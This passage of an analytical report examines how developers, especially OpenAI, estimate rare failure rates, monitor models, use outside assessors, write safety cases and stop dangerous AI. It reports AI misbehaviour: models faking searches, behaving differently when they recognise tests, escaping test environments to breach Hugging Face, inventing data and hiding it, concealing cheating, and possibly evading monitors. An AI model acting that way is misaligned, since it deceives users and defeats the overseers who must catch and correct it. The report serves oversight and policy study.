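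OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models. When the rate of a type of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulation had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time. The simulation's typical prediction of a rate was off by a factor of 1.5.

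The results for GPT-5.4 were more mixed. On the measure the team had chosen in advance, the simulation did no better overall than assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product, which engineers can fix.

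Outsiders can do this too, but less accurately. Estimates based on WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, were off by an average factor of 2.44 across models, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on OpenAI's private data.

The method can't measure rates nearly as low as those that matter for catastrophe. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times a day. An entirely new kind of misbehaviour had to be more common to be spotted, at about 1 in 33,000. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of a million, as we would expect from the rule of three. OpenAI still relies on targeted tests and on red-teaming, in which people or other models search for failures.

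### What the tests don't cover

All of these estimates apply to a particular set of inputs, and new abilities change what people ask for. Once a model can run a laboratory's software, some users will ask it to, and last year's conversations contain no such requests. The simulation of ChatGPT also excluded business customers, programmers' direct access and conversations with attached files. A failure that depends on any of these could be common in practice and missing from the forecast. Williams and colleagues also tried the method on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, with another model imitating the tools, and a third model could hardly distinguish the imitation from the real thing. But those sessions were ordinary work, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test with their usual safeguards off.

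Attackers don't choose their queries at random. If a request has a 1-in-10,000 chance of succeeding, an attacker who automates 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. One who also tries different wordings may need far fewer attempts, as the xenophobia example suggests. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt to the model's replies. When attackers do adapt, the failure rate depends on their skill and patience as much as on the model, and it may rise suddenly when somebody publishes a new jailbreak.

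Red-teaming deals with such attackers more directly, but it can show that a failure is possible without showing how often it will happen. Jones and colleagues point out that a search may turn up failures too rare to occur in real use, and may also miss common ones by testing the wrong inputs.

Failure rates are even harder to estimate for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests. It gave that label to only about 5% of conversations simulated by replaying real ones, close to the rate for real conversations. Replaying real conversations therefore removes the most obvious clues, but a more capable model might find subtler ones. Catching deception also often depends on the model's written reasoning revealing its intentions. If a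 model misbehaves only when it is confident that its actions are real, 3 million tests without a failure provide no upper bound on how often it will misbehave after release.

### From a bad output to a catastrophe

Most bad outputs harm nobody. At the rate measured for GPT-5.4, a billion messages a day would include about 350,000 cases of calculator hacking, usually resulting in a correct sum with a misleading label. Jones and colleagues often counted a reply as dangerous if it contained a certain keyword. To cause harm with such a reply, a reader would still need materials, skill and the wish to hurt people, and the instructions might be wrong or already available in a library.

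A very low rate of bad outputs can also hide a severe danger. Suppose 20 people a year want help with a biological attack and each sends the model 1,000 requests. That is 20,000 requests out of 365 billion. If the model helped every time:

Rate of bad outputs across all uses = 20,000 ÷ 365 billion ≈ 1 in 18 million

Safeguards could fail for every dangerous user while the overall failure rate remained about 90 times too low for OpenAI's simulation to measure. For misuse, developers need to know the chance of failure when a dangerous person asks, but they have few real examples from which to estimate it.

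The rest of the calculation has to come from expert judgement and scenario models. Better sampling can improve one number in such a model without making the overall estimate much more certain. If tests put an attacker's chance of getting help between 1% and 2%, but experts put the chance that an attacker with help succeeds between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the overall estimate still varies by a factor of 200.

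An agent's output can cause harm more directly, because an agent that deletes a database or breaks into a company has done the damage itself. But agents' failures may not be independent, especially when the agents run on the same model and share what they learn, as OpenAI's agents did in July. An average of 1,000 failures a day could mean 1,000 scattered accidents every day, or a million failures together on one day in every thousand. Only the second is likely to be a catastrophe, and tests run only on the other 999 days would show no failures.

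## How do developers monitor their limits and prepare to respond?

A developer that can't measure the chance of a catastrophe directly can track numbers that should rise and fall with it, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous skills. It also needs people with the authority to act when one of those numbers becomes worrying. After July 2026, OpenAI built much of its current system for doing this, and most of the evidence that the system works comes from OpenAI.

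### Pairing a measure of danger with a measure of safety

Stelling and colleagues pair each key risk indicator with a key control indicator to form an if-then rule. If the danger reaches a set level, the developer must show that its safeguards meet a corresponding level, or pause until they do.

Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a thousand people, and expects 20 people a year to attempt one. Its key risk indicator is the AI model's score on a test of biological skills. A risk model converts that score into the chance that an attacker with the AI's help would succeed. The key control indicator is the share of hired testers, posing as attackers, who get past the safeguards.

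| Test score | Chance that an attacker with help succeeds | Largest share that may get past the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 40% to 70% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Above 70% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 |

In every row, multiplying the 20 attackers by the two fractions gives exactly 1 in 10,000. Now suppose the old model scored 35%, the new one scores 55%, and the safeguards let 1 attacker in 50 through:

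Old model: 20 × 1/50 × 1/20,000 = 1 in 50,000 a year

New model: 20 × 1/50 × 1/2,000 = 1 in 5,000 a year

With the same safeguards, the old model's risk was below the developer's tolerance, but the new model's risk is twice that tolerance. The developer must at least halve the share of attackers who get through before it releases the new model.

The middle column is the weak point because it comes from expert judgement, so Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include a safety margin. If the developer required 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 100, it would stay within its tolerance even if the model turned out to be twice as helpful to attackers as the experts thought.

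The most dangerous models need the strictest safeguards, which are also the hardest to verify. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 1 attacker in 1,000 gets through takes about 3,000 attempts without a success, and few companies could find enough skilled people to make that many.

A good result can also go out of date when somebody publishes a new jailbreak, so developers need to keep measuring their safeguards after release.

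### Who watches inside the company

At OpenAI, the last internal check is the board's Safety and Security Committee. SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* reported that it became an independent oversight committee in 2024 under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and could delay a release until OpenAI had addressed the committee's safety concerns. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in 2025, regulators in California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of their agreements with the company, according to Fortune (2025). Those agreements would make it harder for OpenAI to weaken the committee quietly.

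The power to delay a release is less useful against a failure during testing, like the one in July. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote only that decisions in its new stage reviews "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The use of "may" rather than "will" suggests that OpenAI did not want the group to see every decision.

OpenAI isn't unusual in this. Stelling and colleagues found a median score of 20% for risk governance across twelve companies, while a company that copied the best practices of all twelve would have scored 75%. That gap was the largest in their study. Companies could close much of it without new science, for example by setting up an audit team or naming a chief risk officer.

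Anthropic's main instrument is the Risk Report, introduced in its February 2026 policy. The company committed to publishing a report every three to six months that explains how its models' abilities, the possible routes to disaster and the safeguards relate to one another, and how much risk remains overall. Developers usually publish safety documents when they release a model, so a regular schedule helps to cover dangerous prototypes that may never be released. However, Anthropic writes the reports itself, so readers depend on its judgement of what to include.

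Ordinary employees often see a problem first. SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI added a broader channel that lets any employee flag suspected misbehaviour by a model. The safety and alignment teams decide how to handle it. OpenAI promises to publish ready cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Complex cases can take longer.

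Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that an incident can qualify for disclosure without causing harm or belonging to a wider pattern. This makes the channel suitable for near misses. In one of the first six cases, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* describes another, in which an unreleased model passed on instructions to conceal cheating.

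OpenAI points out that the reports don't show how common such behaviour is. The six published cases could be most of what the company found or a small fraction of it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

A reporting channel also works only if staff trust it, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have weakened that trust.

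### The outside assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The table draws on *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, in which thezvi quotes and summarises the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can withhold some information and chooses which staff it meets |
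| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

This is much more access than outsiders usually get. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, compared with the three people who spent six days there after the July break-in. METR can examine intermediate versions of the model, its training records and the alerts it set off. METR also sets its own priorities within the agreed run.

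But the assessors have less access than an employee. They can't read the company's Slack messages, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of their teams. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than METR proposed. None of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

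Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so the magazine's hostile tone is unsurprising. The three dismissed researchers, who also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise, have their own quarrel with the company. But the published terms fall short of employee-like access, so the complaint doesn't depend on trusting the magazine or the researchers.

Apollo's right to publish matters as much as its access. It will write two public reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

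These terms look better than some earlier ones. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post.

Money is another possible threat to independence. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it accepts free access and computing credit from the developers it studies. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Even an honest assessor may be aware that a developer it angers might not invite it back.

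Even investigators with generous access can run short of time. To read all of the July agents' 70,000 or so messages and files during six eight-hour days at OpenAI, each of the three investigators would have had to read about eight a minute. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the work of the agents doing the analysis often missed key details or was wrong.

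Assessors also need to test the version that people will use. The UK AI Security Institute couldn't verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 before its release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed a problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

### Safety cases as a condition for training

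In late September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which has to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion, not just list completed tests.

Stelling and colleagues write that developers usually argue that a model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. OpenAI can no longer make the first argument about Astra's hacking, since it has placed Astra at its Critical level. It has to rely on safeguards and the model's good behaviour, and both arguments become weaker as a model gets harder to monitor.

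According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's guidelines also ask for recorded dissent, including premortems, as well as approvals, audits, an account of the remaining risk and a plan for escalating incidents. Several senior leaders review the safety case, and each can veto the run. These leaders include a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report by IT之家. The leaders responsible for the run answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

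Counting safety work in research managers' performance reviews is promising because it gives them a personal reason to care about work that would otherwise only slow them down. Giving several reviewers a veto also helps, as long as they judge independently. If they all rely on the same summary and it leaves out a fatal flaw, they will all miss it.

By November, OpenAI had begun requiring an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). Researchers therefore can't leave the safety case until after the experiment. The approved cases may be less demanding than full safety cases, which remain an aspiration.

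AI development differs most from aviation and nuclear power in who has to be convinced. Aircraft manufacturers and reactor operators must satisfy a regulator that has no stake in the product. At OpenAI, all the named approvers work for the company, and some of them lead the research that the safety case could stop. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deploying a system. An aircraft maker can make such an argument about a finished design, but OpenAI has to argue that it is safe to continue a training run that will change the model, perhaps giving it abilities that nobody has tested. OpenAI therefore needs to repeat the argument as the run goes on, and to decide beforehand which unexpected results would invalidate it.

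The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company. OpenAI covers those uses in separate stage reviews.

### Would OpenAI have caught the July break-in?

OpenAI's new monitoring system examines its models' activity, including their reasoning and tool use, and alerts human responders when something looks wrong. To test it, the company replayed the recorded activity of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today.

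Thirty hours is plenty of time to stop a test, but the replay is poor evidence that the new monitoring would work as well on an unfamiliar attack. OpenAI ran the replay itself, after its engineers had spent weeks studying the attack. The agents in the recording also couldn't react to the new monitoring, whereas live agents might have tried to hide from it.

The September incident is better evidence, because it happened live. The system flagged the model's escape to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This account also comes from OpenAI, and one success doesn't establish a detection rate. Outsiders could learn more if an assessor staged several new escapes without warning the team on duty, then published how many the system caught.

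Detection figures also mean little without the number of false alarms. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 involves a serious breach, and a monitor catches 95% of breaches but also flags 1% of harmless sessions. Among a million sessions:

Real alerts = 100 × 0.95 = 95

False alerts = 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about 1 alert in 106 is real. Staff who investigate a hundred false alarms in a row will start to expect the next one to be false, which is one way normalisation of deviance begins.

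OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity after an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false positive, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This rule is sensible because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, the reverse of what happened before Challenger's last launch. The alert can take up to 30 minutes and the investigation another 30, so the agents should have about an hour before staff pause them.

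The rule would still allow the mistake made on 27 June if staff can dismiss an alert because they recognise the test. They need to check whether the agents are doing something the test didn't authorise.

### Stopping the work

In *From Crisis to Control* (2024), Kevin Neilon of the think tank Rethink Priorities presents a proposal by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy for handling incidents after a model's release. The developer first chooses triggers for a response, such as unusual patterns of use, and writes a playbook that sets out what each person should do and whom to contact. It then monitors the model, carries out the response, and afterwards repairs the damage and reviews what happened. Most of the value lies in the preparation, because a team that hasn't agreed in advance who may switch off a profitable product loses hours debating it during the emergency.

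In research, OpenAI's Control Room system blocks further output from a model within 35 seconds after someone or something orders the job to stop. If Control Room itself breaks down, all requests are refused. Under the September guidelines, an urgent alert that nobody acknowledges in time should pause the run automatically, which avoids a common delay when the person on call is asleep.

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, in 2023, planned safety drills to test how the company would cope with an emergency, but no frontier developer seems to have published the results of one. OpenAI continually has its models attack its containment, but that tests the barriers, not the managers. The failures of June and July happened largely because people did not understand an alert or did not act on it. An unannounced drill could show whether a junior employee would stop an expensive training run at three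 in the morning, and whether others at the company would support that decision.

### What the law makes developers report

The reporting deadlines vary with the law and the harm.

| Rules | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU Code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
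| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code, a death | 10 days |
| EU Code, other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Reporting deadlines generally run from when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's part in it. Short deadlines therefore penalize a company for keeping quiet about an incident but don't address a failure to notice one, which was OpenAI's main problem in July.

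A deadline that starts at discovery could make a developer less keen to look for problems. The remedy is to require monitoring and have someone check it, and several states are moving toward this. On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Illinois will require audits from 2028. At the current pace, developers will have replaced their best models several times by then.

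The framework OpenAI wrote for its legal duties covers its released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, though the usefulness of those summaries depends on the quality of the assessments.

### Two proposals for stopping a dangerous model

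In September 2026 California's governor ordered state agencies to recommend further safeguards for the most powerful AI systems. Anthropic and OpenAI sent proposals in October, and they disagreed about who should be able to stop a dangerous model. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, a Russian news report, compares the two proposals.

Anthropic wants the state's attorney general to be able to ask a court to suspend a model if an independent assessment confirms a risk of catastrophic harm. The suspension could cover the model's release, its use inside the company or its further development. OpenAI wants the law to make developers build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat appears. Because stopping a danger might mean ending a training run, isolating one agent or cutting off its network access, OpenAI rejects the idea of a single off switch.

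The two ideas solve different problems. A court can't act within 35 seconds, so it couldn't stop agents that are already breaking out. A shutdown mechanism is fast, but if the developer controls it, it won't stop a developer that sees the danger and carries on anyway. Anthropic also proposes technical "circuit breakers" much like OpenAI's mechanisms, so a state could adopt both plans. Neither plan would recall a model whose weights are public because, as OpenAI points out, a developer can't always shut down copies running on other people's computers.

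Anthropic would also require risk reports at least every six months, covering internal models that are much more capable than the public ones. A state-run fund would pay assessors so that they wouldn't depend on the companies they assess. OpenAI would separate technical assessments from yearly audits of whether a company follows its own rules and meets its legal duties. The four agreements OpenAI signed in November don't include such an audit.

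### Would anyone notice slow drift?

Most of these arrangements, including monitoring systems, shutdown mechanisms and reporting deadlines, respond only to an event that looks bad enough by itself. They suit a sudden breach, but an organisation whose standards slip gradually may produce only a series of small problems, each a little worse than the last, without triggering a response.

Return to the developer that may let at most 1 attacker in 100 past its safeguards. Suppose the share starts at 0.5% and grows by a fifth every quarter:

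0.5% → 0.6% → 0.72% → 0.86% → 1.04%

A manager who compares each result with the previous one sees only modest changes, but the fourth increase clearly breaches the fixed limit of 1%. Key indicators can therefore catch drift, as long as the developer writes the limit down early and doesn't move it when the result arrives.

OpenAI's handling of a hijacked German wiki shows how a system built around incidents can easily miss drift. According to CNA, OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the episode because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That resemblance is a reasonable ground for skipping a news announcement, but people looking for drift need to know when behaviour recurs.

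Counting a model's attempts to misbehave, as well as its successes, would help developers. thezvi wants OpenAI to treat every attempt as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. If safeguards block 99% of attempts and attempts rise from 100 a month to 400, successes rise only from about one a month to four. Developers could mistake that increase for bad luck, but they would be unlikely to miss 300 extra attempts.

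Regular Risk Reports and yearly audits are better placed to notice drift because they happen on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. They can still miss it, because an auditor who checks a developer against its own rules will pass one that loosened the rules first. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Without a published record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders struggle to tell a sensible update from a retreat from a commitment.

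An assessor who returns can compare a developer's current standards with its earlier ones. METR has been evaluating OpenAI's models since GPT-4 in 2023, so it could compare the models' behavior and its own level of access from year to year. Transluce's first assessment lasts only six weeks, but Transluce and OpenAI plan a second of about eight weeks in early 2027. The second would also examine how test results affect decisions to release a model. Any drift in standards is most likely to show in how managers respond to bad results.
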